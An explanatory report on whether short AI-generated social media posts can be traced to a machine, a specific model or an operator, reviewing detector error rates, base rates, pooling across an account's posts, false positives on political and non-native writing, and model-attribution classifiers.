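# Can short AI-generated posts be reliably traced to their source model or operator?

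## What it means to trace a short post, and how tracing is scored

Tracing a text means using its words to identify who or what produced it. Scholars have long done this with disputed letters and anonymous pamphlets, mostly by comparing habits of style. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now possible authors too, and anyone can have one write a thousand posts about a politician in an afternoon. Platforms, election officials, journalists and researchers would like to determine from a post whether a model wrote it, which model it was, and who was operating it.

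Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and a typical social media post or comment is a hundred tokens or fewer. If an account has published 20 posts about an election, each about 45 words long, that is roughly 60 tokens per post and 1,200 for the account. An investigator could make three different claims about these posts: that a machine wrote them, that one particular model (the source model) wrote them, or that a particular person or organisation (the operator) had them generated and published.

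### A machine, a model, an operator

It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes the steps, from statistical resemblance to machine text, to a conclusion about the kind of source, to a claim about what a particular person did, and finally to an accusation of rule-breaking. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply.

It is not always clear whether a post counts as machine-written. A voter may draft a post and ask a chatbot to tidy the grammar. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested this case by having five models polish 300 human texts, written before language models were common, to varying degrees and running the results through twelve detectors. After minimal polishing by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, individual detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts as AI-generated. Whether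 those flags are errors depends on how much machine help counts as machine writing, which the law has not settled. The EU's AI Act exempts "assistive" uses of AI from its marking rules but does not define the word, as Puccetti (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) lists other in-between cases, including machine translation, human editing of a model's draft, and "cyborg" accounts, where a bot writes most of the posts and a person steps in to handle replies.

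Establishing that a machine wrote all 20 posts would not identify the source model, because many models write in broadly similar ways and the operator may have a private one. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) adapted commercial and open models to the style of Twitter by training them further on at most 2,000 tweets, at an estimated cost of 3 cents to $26 per model. An operator who did the same would be using a model that no investigator had sampled.

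Identifying the model that wrote a post does not identify the operator. The large commercial models serve a very large number of customers, so two accounts with the same source model may have nothing else in common. One campaign can also use several models, so posts from different models may have the same operator. The company that provides the model is not the publisher and may not be responsible for the wording. Puccetti describes how someone can take text that carries a provider's watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices) and edit it into something malicious without removing the watermark, which then points to a company whose model never produced the harmful version. Conversely, a leaked payroll could prove who ran an account without showing that a machine wrote any of its posts.

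Work on attribution in other fields makes the same separation. For cyber operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and does not treat a finding at one level as a finding at another. For images and video, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends that an attribution stop at the level the evidence justifies, because the person who publishes a file may not be the person who generated it. For accounts run by AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision, *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no single post can show whether the agent acted on its own or followed private instructions, even if everyone agrees that a machine wrote the post. The records that could connect an agent to its operator are held in different places. According to *Who Owns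 This Agent?* (2026), the affected service sees the account and its traffic, while the company behind the model holds the logs that identify the customer.

### Error rates and base rates

A detector is software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, using the text alone. It flags a post whose score is at or above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written posts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written posts that it flags. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) write the score of a text s as D(s) and the threshold as γ, so a text is flagged when D(s) ≥ γ. Lowering γ raises both rates. The same two rates can score a test for a particular model or operator, but the false positives then come from every other possible source, including other models and operators.

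The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. It measures how many times more probable the flag is if the claim is true than if the stated alternative is true. A test with 80% true positives and 1% false positives has a likelihood ratio of 80, so a flag from it is strong evidence. But the odds that a flagged post is machine-written are not necessarily 80 to 1, because they also depend on the base rate, the share of machine-written posts among all the posts tested.

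Suppose a test catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 5% of a million posts are machine-written, it flags 40,000 machine-written posts and 9,500 human ones, so 81% of its flags are right. If only 0.5% are machine-written, it flags 4,000 machine-written posts and 9,950 human ones, so 29% of its flags are right.

| Machine-written share of a million posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
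|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 40% | 320,000 | 6,000 | 98% |

The shortcut is to multiply odds. A base rate of 5% means the odds that a post is machine-written are 5 to 95. Multiplying by 80 makes them 400 to 95, which is a probability of 81%.

All three rows are realistic in some setting. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) estimated that the machine-written share on Reddit rose from 1.31% to 2.45% between January 2022 and October 2024. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 estimate that more than 40% of long-form LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. These base rates come from detectors, so they include the detectors' errors. The Reddit series starts ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so much of the initial 1.31% is probably false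 positives.

Commercial detectors often report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated", which may not be the probability that the post is AI-generated. Schnell points out that the figure may be a rescaled score, a percentile, or the estimated fraction of AI-like sentences. Even a calibrated probability assumes a base rate of AI-generated text, which may be very different from the rate on the platform where the post appeared.

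### Why 60 tokens hold so little

Most words in a post could plausibly have come from either a person or a model. Each token shifts the odds slightly one way or the other, and an ideal test would multiply these small likelihood ratios together. The systematic part of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of tokens, n, while the random scatter grows only with √n. Machine-written texts are therefore hard to distinguish from human ones when they are short and become easier to distinguish as they get longer.

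Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, turn this into a formula for detectors that average a score over tokens. To reach a chosen pair of error rates, a text needs at least

n* = (1/ρ) · [(z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

tokens. Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average per-token scores of human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their spreads. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is a discount for the fact that neighbouring tokens are not independent. The two z values come from the normal distribution: 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.84 for a true-positive rate of 80%. The gap between the averages is squared, so halving it quadruples the text required. In a simulation with a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation and ρ of about 0.54, the formula asks for 298 tokens. At 50 tokens the same test caught 15% of machine texts, and at 100 tokens 31%.

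Better software can improve detection only up to a limit. Chakraborty and colleagues use a standard result about total variation distance, which ranges from 0 (two sources produce every text equally often) to 1 (they never produce the same text). No test's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than this distance. If the distance between human and machine posts of 60 tokens is 0.1, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of the machine-written ones. Nobody knows the distance for election posts, and it changes with the model and the prompt.

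Text length also affects how many human texts a fixed threshold flags. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on 200-token texts so that 1% of human texts exceed it. Scores of shorter texts vary more, so more human texts exceed it. If the average human score stays the same, Janga and Zhan's formula gives a false-positive rate of about 12% at 50 tokens and about 10% for the election account's 60-token posts. In real detectors, the rate can rise or fall. For Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, it rose from a nominal 5% at 200 tokens to 16.7% at 50. For a simpler detector, based only on how probable a single model finds the text, it fell to 3.5%, because human text scores lower on it when the text is short. That detector also had fewer true positives.

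A bare claim of "1% false positives" therefore means very little. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, tested a detector on human texts of 50 words. The false-positive rate was 26.9% at the detector's default threshold, 5.6% at a threshold calibrated on full-length passages, and 1.5% at one calibrated on texts cut to 50 words. The study recommends that any tool report the error rate for the length of the text it is checking. Differences between detectors can be even larger. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers and got false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. True-positive rates also depend on which model wrote the text. In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero classified 94.5% of tweets correctly when the machine-written half came from ordinary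 GPT-4o, but only 49.4%, no better than chance, when it came from their adapted version.

Researchers who measure AI writing on social media mostly leave out short posts. Wu and colleagues scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts and dropped everything under 50 words. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, kept only texts of at least 250 tokens. None of the election account's posts would have qualified for either dataset. When researchers do score texts this short, a flag's likelihood ratio is far below 80. In Janga and Zhan's tests on 50-token texts, Binoculars, with a threshold set for that length, flagged 21.6% of machine texts and 4.9% of human ones, a ratio of about 4.4. At a base rate of 5%, fewer than one in five such flags would be right.

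### Testing an account's posts together

Pooling, which means testing many posts from one account together on the assumption that they share a source, may make tracing more reliable. If the posts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so twenty posts that each favour machine authorship by 2 to 1 would together favour it by about a million to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as human and machine text differ at all, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. The number of samples required grows at least with the inverse square of the distance for a single sample, so detecting a small difference takes many samples but is still possible.

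Experiments support this. Fraser and colleagues report a 2022 result in which joining ten tweets raised a detector's accuracy from 80% to nearly 100%, though against the much weaker models of that time. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) averages a detector's scores over all the messages of each Twitter account. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The result was 0.72 for single messages and about 0.97 for accounts with 20 messages, the size of the election account. The bots in that dataset date from 2023 or earlier and had revealed themselves in their own messages, so a careful operator today would probably be harder to catch.

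Pooling has to combine all the scores. Flagging an account as soon as any one post is flagged makes a false accusation more likely with each new post. With a false-positive rate of 1% per post, a human author of 20 posts has an 18% chance of at least one flag. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a sound way to test posts as they come in. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, post after post, that the scores will differ from those of known human texts. The tester declares the source a machine only when the money has grown a hundredfold, which keeps the chance of ever accusing a typical human author to 1%, however many posts there are.

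The weak point is the word "typical", because errors that come from the author's own style recur in every post, while independent errors cancel out over 20 posts. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written by humans, with an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, but if they had erred independently, they would all have flagged at most three. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a general bound. If a person's writing lies within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a model's output, any detector that catches 80% of the model's texts must also flag at least 75% of that person's. For the election account, that means about 15 flags out of 20 against an honest author, and naively multiplying the likelihood ratios would make them look like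 overwhelming proof.

The best remedy is a sample of the same person's earlier writing, so that the comparison is with that person rather than a typical human. Garland recommends something similar for students. An account created a month before the election has no such sample. Pooling also gives misleading results if the account has more than one source. Suppose the 80%-and-1% test flags exactly three of the 20 posts. An entirely human account would produce three or more flags about one time in a thousand, and an entirely machine-written one would produce three or fewer less than one time in a billion. The most likely explanation is a person who sometimes uses a chatbot, but a test that only compares "all human" with "all machine" doesn't include that possibility.

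## Deciding whether a short post was written by a machine

Detectors come in two main types. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and machine text from labelled examples. Predictability scores need no such examples and measure how easily a language model could have predicted the text. Both can do well on a long article from a familiar model but often do badly on a 45-word post from an unknown one, largely because of the information each needs in advance.

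### How the two types work

To build a trained classifier, a developer usually starts with a small existing language model such as RoBERTa and collects a set of human texts and a set of machine texts. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and an added final layer turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights so that machine texts score closer to 1 and human texts closer to 0. The classifier relies on whatever differences separated the two sets, including those unrelated to authorship, such as topic or length. The training data therefore needs to include texts from the source model, or from one that writes much like it, and human texts that resemble the posts in question.

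A predictability score exploits the fact that a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The detector runs the post through a "measurement model" and records the probability of each token that actually appears. After "we need to make our voices", the model might give "heard" a probability of 0.9 and "louder" 0.01. The simplest score is the average of the logarithms,

L = (1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

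where xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens. "Heard" adds −0.1 to the sum and "louder" adds −4.6. Models mostly write high-probability tokens, so machine text tends to have a higher L than human text.

Human writing full of stock phrases can also be highly probable under a language model, so a detector that relies on probability alone can mistake it for machine text. Newer methods try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's probability under a model with that of the alternatives the model would typically have produced at the same positions. Binoculars uses two similar models and divides the text's improbability under one of them by the improbability, under that same model, of the other's predictions. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

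Ideally, the measurement model is the source model itself. Outsiders generally can't get the necessary probabilities from a closed commercial model, so they use an open model as a stand-in. Even a method that needs no training data needs human posts of the right length and kind to calibrate its threshold.

### Tests with and without knowledge of the source model

Dawkins and colleagues ran both types on tweets. They took 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 contentious topics, such as Brexit and abortion, and generated 505,159 posts on the same topics. The base models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open Llama models from Meta. Some prompts asked for a paraphrase of a human tweet, repeated up to three times. Others asked for ten variations on a human tweet, or for a new tweet based only on a description of a topic and a stance. The fine-tuned versions, trained further on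 800 or 2,000 real tweets, got only the description.

The main tests are "idealized", meaning that the investigator already has nearly all the information useful for detection. The researchers trained the classifier on posts with the same source model, prompt and topics as the test posts. For the predictability methods, they used the source model itself to measure predictability wherever it was open. They set every threshold on human tweets from the same collection. Binoculars was the only predictability method they could run for the closed GPT models. They also tested GPTZero as an outsider would use it, with no knowledge of the source model. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini posts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human tweets.

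| How GPT-4o-mini wrote the posts | Binoculars | Classifier (idealized) | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a human tweet | 1% | 58–84% | 22–42% |
| Variation on a human tweet | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| From a topic and stance only | 1% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned, from a topic and stance | 2–4% | 14–16% | 1–3% |

A test that flags 1% of machine posts and 1% of human posts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags carry no information. This can be hard to see from accuracy figures. On the topic-and-stance posts, Binoculars was 76% accurate at a threshold that weighted false positives and false negatives equally, but it caught only 1% of machine posts at the strict threshold.

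The near-perfect result in the third row is probably due largely to surface features. GPT-4o's tweets averaged about 210 characters, compared with 140 for human tweets, and were full of emojis. Fine-tuning removed both differences and raised swearing to about the human rate, even though the tweets used for tuning had passed OpenAI's content filter.

Classifiers detect a tuned model's posts less accurately when they are trained on posts from a different model. A classifier trained on posts from one tuned Llama model correctly classified 86.4% of that model's posts and matching human tweets. Accuracy was 78.2% when the training posts came from a related model, tuned with the same procedure on more tweets from the same collection. When the training posts came from untuned models, accuracy on the tuned ones was between 50% and 56%, which is close to guessing.

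In the same study, 250 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted tweets into human and machine. They were right 61.2% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. If the mistakes fell evenly on both sides, one person's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for ordinary GPT-4o and 1.2 for the fine-tuned version. These results come from the better judges, because the researchers discarded the answers of the 94 people who labelled as human at least one of two planted giveaways, one of which began "As an AI assistant". The judges had looked for good grammar, formal language, emojis and generic content, which were misleading cues for the fine-tuned model.

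Practice may help people recognize machine text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite research showing that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can spot it accurately. That research used whole articles, however, and a 45-word post contains much less evidence, even for an expert.

### Posts that imitate real users

An operator can get closer to human style without fine-tuning a model. In a June 2026 study, Trokhymovych and colleagues gave models a real Reddit or Telegram user's profile, and in some cases that user's past conversations, then had them reply in the user's place at about the same length. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages. The researchers replaced the long dashes and curly quotation marks that models tend to use with plainer ones. They report AUC, the ranking measure on which 0.5 means guessing.

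| Detector | Up to 50 characters | 50–150 | Over 150 | Written by Gemma (small) | Written by Qwen (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their best classifier | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.607 |

The election account's posts would have about 250 characters each, which puts them in the most favourable column, because both detectors do better on longer messages. The larger model's messages are harder to detect, and that model is probably closer to what an operator would use at the end of 2026. Giving the models the user's past conversations also made detection harder, lowering the best classifier's AUC from 0.986 to 0.953.

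These figures come from messages by the same two models that supplied the classifier's training data. On tweets from real bots that it had not trained on, its AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.714. Another classifier's AUC fell further, from 0.999 on its own dataset to 0.620 on the bots. An investigator examining a new account is also testing posts the classifier has not trained on, so the high figures in the table are a poor guide to how well it will work.

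### Commercial detectors on texts under 50 words

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, got much better results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews to novels, and had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to each. The commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on the full set.

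About 160 of the human passages were under 50 words and so resemble posts. On these, Pangram's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 2.5% depending on genre, and GPTZero's from 0% to 3.3%. Outside news, Pangram missed at most 7% of the short machine texts and GPTZero at most 20%. For news, their worst miss rates were 22% and 44%, but those fractions imply only nine texts per model. A third product, OriginalityAI, rejected some texts as too short, so the researchers left it out. An old open-source RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of the short human texts.

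These results may be so much better than those on tweets because the prompt gave each model a topic and a word count but no human text to imitate. GPTZero also caught 95% of the GPT-4o-mini tweets written without human text to imitate. The sample is also small. If a detector flags none of 58 human-written blog posts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. Some of the machine texts may also have been too easy to detect. One of the printed examples of a short "news" text from Claude Sonnet 4 is a polite refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism.

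The same detectors were also tested on machine text rewritten by StealthGPT, a service designed to evade detection. Pangram still missed no more than 5% of it in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

For an investigator, the most useful part of the paper is probably its method for comparing detectors, called a policy cap. The user first chooses the largest share of human texts they will accept flagging, say 0.5%. They then raise each detector's threshold until it flags no more than that share of a human sample, and compare how much machine text each one misses. This avoids comparing raw scores, whose meaning varies between products and even between genres. For example, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

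With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the machine passages from any model, OriginalityAI missed between 1% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it gave about 14 human passages a score at or near the maximum and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 3%.

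The researchers set these caps on the whole collection, half of which is novel excerpts averaging nearly a thousand words. Capping false positives on posts would require repeating the process with posts, and with many more than 160 of them, because 0.5% of 160 is less than one text.

### False positives on political posts

A large supply of short texts that are certainly human-written would solve this problem. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) uses old posts for this purpose. OpenAI released GPT-2, the first model that could write passable paragraphs, in 2019. Anything older is almost certainly human-written, so any flag on it can be counted as a false positive. The paper's tables label the early comments "2019", so some may be slightly newer than GPT-2, but very few people were posting its output then.

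They used comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News and from three Reddit forums, one each for Democrats, Republicans and fans of Black Twitter. A separate set of 1,651 YouTube comments from 2019 and 2024 was about LGBTQ+ people. They kept only comments of more than 50 tokens, because preliminary tests on shorter ones gave even more false positives. The election account's posts would be barely long enough to qualify.

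The detectors included Binoculars, RADAR, Ghostbuster and RAIDAR. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model that was rewarded for fooling it. Ghostbuster feeds probabilities from several weak language models into a classifier. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the text and counts the changes, on the theory that models alter machine text less than human text. Before the audit, the researchers calibrated the detectors they could retrain, including RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, to a false-positive rate of 1% on the original benchmarks. The table gives the share of early comments that each detector flagged.

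| Detector | CNN | MSNBC | Fox | Democrats | Republicans | Black Twitter | LGBTQ+ topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 14% | 17% | 15% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 19–21% |
| Ghostbuster | 17% | 21% | 19% | 13% | 18% | 13% | 27–30% |
| Binoculars | – | – | – | 15% | 15% | 21% | 24–25% |
| RADAR | 66% | 69% | 66% | 62% | 40% | 73% | 69–70% |

False-positive rates calibrated to 1% rose to between 9% and 30%, and RADAR flagged most of the text it was given. Dutta and colleagues tried to fix RAIDAR by adding its worst false positives to the training data, labelled as human, and retraining until it met the 1% target again. This lowered its false-positive rate from 15% to 9% on Fox comments, but only from 17% to 15% on MSNBC comments.

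They also conclude that the detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. On Reddit, RADAR's gap between the Democratic and Republican forums is large and RAIDAR's is moderate, but Ghostbuster's is in the opposite direction. On YouTube, the detectors flagged MSNBC comments slightly more often than Fox comments, mostly within the margin of error, but two of the three flagged CNN comments less often than Fox comments. The political skew evidently depends on the detector and the forum, so a platform would have to measure its own.

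The results for minority groups are also mixed. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged comments on LGBTQ+ topics more often than the channels' comments in general, while RADAR flagged both at similar rates. Among the three Reddit forums, the Black Twitter forum had the highest flag rates from RADAR and Binoculars and the lowest from RAIDAR.

Non-native writers are the best-known group that detectors flag too often. Schnell recounts that in the 2023 experiment with their essays, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary. Machine help made the essays look more human, as one would expect from detectors that treat rare words as a sign of human writing. Schnell warns that the figures describe the tools of 2023.

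More recently, Park and colleagues ran detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Detectors using simple token statistics flagged essentially all of them, while Binoculars flagged almost none. After human editors improved the English, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

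These manuscripts have a median length of 950 words, so the rates don't apply to posts. Binoculars had a false-positive rate of nearly 0% on academic papers, compared with 15% to 25% on political comments in the audit.

### Whether old posts can stand in for new ones

People wrote differently in 2018, so the audit's false positive rate could be too high or too low for current posts. Old Reddit comments may be in the measurement models' training data, which would make them unusually predictable and inflate the false positives. But classifiers have usually learned what human writing looks like from old posts, so they might do worse on new ones. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like it.

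Dutta and colleagues also ran the detectors on comments from 2024, which partly tests this objection. As long as a detector flags machine posts at least as often as human ones, its false-positive rate is no higher than its overall flag rate. Ghostbuster's rates hardly changed. Binoculars' rate on the Republican forum fell from 15% to 10%, so its false positives there may have become rarer. RAIDAR's rate on the same forum doubled, from 11% to 22%. Machine-written comments can explain only a little of that increase if they made up about 2.5% of comments, as other researchers estimated for Reddit in 2024. The objection is therefore partly right. False-positive rates can change by a factor of two within a few years, but they have not fallen from 15% to 1%.

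A classifier trained on the platforms' own posts does much better. The one in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* wrongly flagged 1.7% of Reddit texts from 2018 to 2021, and its flag rate on live posts stayed steady at about that level through 2022 until ChatGPT arrived. Most of its texts were longer than a tweet. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports something similar for commercial tools on long text: 

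In the admissions study, GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave an "AI" label to essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher if "mixed" labels counted as flags.

Nobody can repeat these checks on recent posts, because nobody can be sure which ones people wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates false-positive rates from web pages that predate 2022, separately by language, type of site and length. It then allows for the rates to have changed since, so its results include that uncertainty. The shortest pages it uses have 500 characters, about twice the length of an election post.

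### Why pooling helps less than it seems

Averaging a detector's scores over 20 posts does nothing about the errors that come from the author's own style.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of the variation in human scores that comes from differences between authors, with the rest coming from differences between one author's posts. Then m posts by one author are worth only

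m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent posts. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for people and machines, and that the average machine post scores one standard deviation above the average human one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a single post is then caught 9% of the time. The table gives the share of machine accounts caught when the test wrongly flags 1% of human accounts.

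| Share of variation due to the author (r) | Independent posts that 20 are worth | Caught with 20 posts | Caught with unlimited posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 62% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 27% | 31% |

If r is 0.3, an investigator who reads every post from each account would still catch fewer than a third of machine accounts at that error rate.

The value of r for election posts is unknown, but the bot accounts in the data of Trokhymovych and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Under the same assumptions, pooling 20 independent messages would have raised the AUC from 0.72 to above 0.99. The actual AUC was 0.97, which is what about ten independent messages would give, so r is about 0.05. That is encouraging, but in this model an AUC of 0.97 still means catching only about 63% of the bot accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. The study does not report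 how many human accounts its detector would flag at a given threshold, which is the number an investigator needs most.

An average also doesn't show how often a detector flags the worst-affected authors. RADAR flagged 73% of the comments on the Black Twitter forum as machine-written, so a typical commenter there would have about 15 of 20 posts flagged.

Adding more detectors runs into the same problem, because detectors make some of the same errors. Visokay and colleagues considered using the commercial version of Pangram alongside the open version, but rejected it because the two versions' errors were too similar. They used Binoculars instead, which works on a different principle. Running many detectors and reporting a flag from any one of them is worse still. In the 2023 experiment, 89 of the 91 human essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

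Measuring changes in detector scores can remove a constant bias. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) measures how much a community's average detector score changed after ChatGPT's release and subtracts the change in comparison communities. If a detector overscores some writers by a fixed amount, that amount cancels when earlier scores are subtracted from later ones. If known machine posts score S units above human ones and the average has risen by δ, the share of machine-written posts has risen by δ/S. The same subtraction could work for a single account with a long history, provided that the author's style and subjects have not changed for some other reason.

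### What a detector would say about the election account

The account has no such history, so the outcome depends mostly on how the operator produced the posts. The tweet experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggest a range. With GPTZero's threshold set to flag 1% of human tweets, the expected number of flags among 20 posts is as follows.

| Who or what wrote the 20 posts | Expected flags |
|---|---|
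| A typical human | 0.2 |
| A chatbot given a topic and a stance | 17–19 |
| A chatbot rewording human tweets | 2–8 |
| A fine-tuned model | 0.1–0.5 |

Seventeen flags would be strong evidence against a typical human author. The main innocent explanation would then be a person whose style sets off the detector. To test that, the investigator needs comparison accounts from people who posted about elections before late 2022, on the same platform and in similar English. They would draw 20 posts of about 45 words from each account, average the scores, and compare the suspect account's average with the others. It takes about 300 such accounts, with none scoring as high as the suspect, to support a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

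Two to eight flags are hard to interpret. A chatbot rewording human tweets would produce that many, and so would an ordinary political commenter if the threshold came from the wrong kind of text, as Binoculars' 15% false-positive rate on the Reddit forums shows. Zero flags would be equally consistent with a human author and with an operator who spent a few dollars on fine-tuning, so that result can't rule out machine-written posts.

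## Naming the model that wrote a post

If a detector flags 17 of the 20 election posts, the investigator has good reason to think that a machine wrote them and can try to find out which model it was. The usual tool is another classifier, trained with one class for each candidate model. These classifiers are nearly perfect on passages of a hundred words or more if their training data included text from the source model. They do badly on short posts that could come from any of hundreds of models, and testing more posts doesn't remove their worst errors.

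### How a classifier tells models apart

Models write differently because their developers train them on different text and then tune them towards different ideas of a good answer. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research that could distinguish even models that differed only in their random starting values or the order of their training data. Samples collected through a company's service also reflect that service's settings, which the company can change.

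To find out which writing habits identify a model, Modarres and colleagues put the same 799 open-ended prompts to eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They converted the answers to numbers in four ways and trained a classifier on each version. They then repeated the test after cutting up to 15 words from each end of every answer and removing formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

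| What the classifier measures | Full answers | Stripped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and punctuation, such as paragraphs, lists and commas | 52% | 26% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics, such as the share of function words | 61% | 50% |
| Words, word pairs and strings of 3 to 5 characters | 80% | 68% |
| A text embedding (numbers from another model that represent the text's meaning and style) | 66% | 51% |
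| All four | 81% | 67% |

The classifier behind these figures is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature for each model. If one model uses a phrase more often than the others, that phrase gets a positive weight for that model. For a new text, the classifier adds up the weights for each model and converts the eight totals into probabilities that sum to 100%.

Word choice is the most useful feature for identifying the model that wrote a text. It can be used on social media posts, which have no headings and few paragraphs. But a 45-word post may contain few or none of that model's characteristic phrases.

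Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built ATLAS, a method that works more like the predictability scores used for detection. They lightly adjusted copies of one open language model, training one copy to predict the text of each candidate family. Each copy then gives a probability to every token of the disputed text. In the simplest form of the method, if the Claude copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the GPT and Gemini copies give it 0.1, Claude scores 1 for that token and the other two score 0.5. ATLAS averages each family's scores over all tokens and picks the family with the highest average. Since no token can score above 1, a single odd word can't decide the result.

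### Scores on news articles and on social media

*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test across languages. It used news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and by seven models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models wrote theirs from the headlines of real articles. Each of the eight sources supplied about 1,000 training and 300 test articles per language, averaging under 512 words.

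The study reports macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed texts and wrong labels and counts every source equally. Guessing would score about 0.125. The two best classifiers, both adapted from a small Qwen language model, scored 0.93. Binoculars, a detector built to tell machine text from human text, scored 0.16.

The classifiers scored lower on languages missing from their training data. The table shows the best score on all 18 languages combined.

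| Languages in the training data | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.68 |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 0.72 |
| All 18 | 0.93 |

La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian transfers well because its many word endings force a classifier to learn deeper patterns. English was among the harder languages to attribute, perhaps because models write it so fluently that their styles converge.

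Trokhymovych and colleagues then used social media posts to test the classifiers trained on all 18 languages. The best average score was 0.24. The best score on English posts was 0.32, from a classifier that had scored 0.78 on English news. The two classifiers that had led on news fell to about 0.2. There are several possible reasons for the drop. The classifiers were not trained on posts, and posts are shorter than articles. The machine-written posts were also mostly rephrased human ones, as the researchers point out, so the models had little freedom in what to write. Training on posts would probably recover some of the loss, but the study didn't test this.

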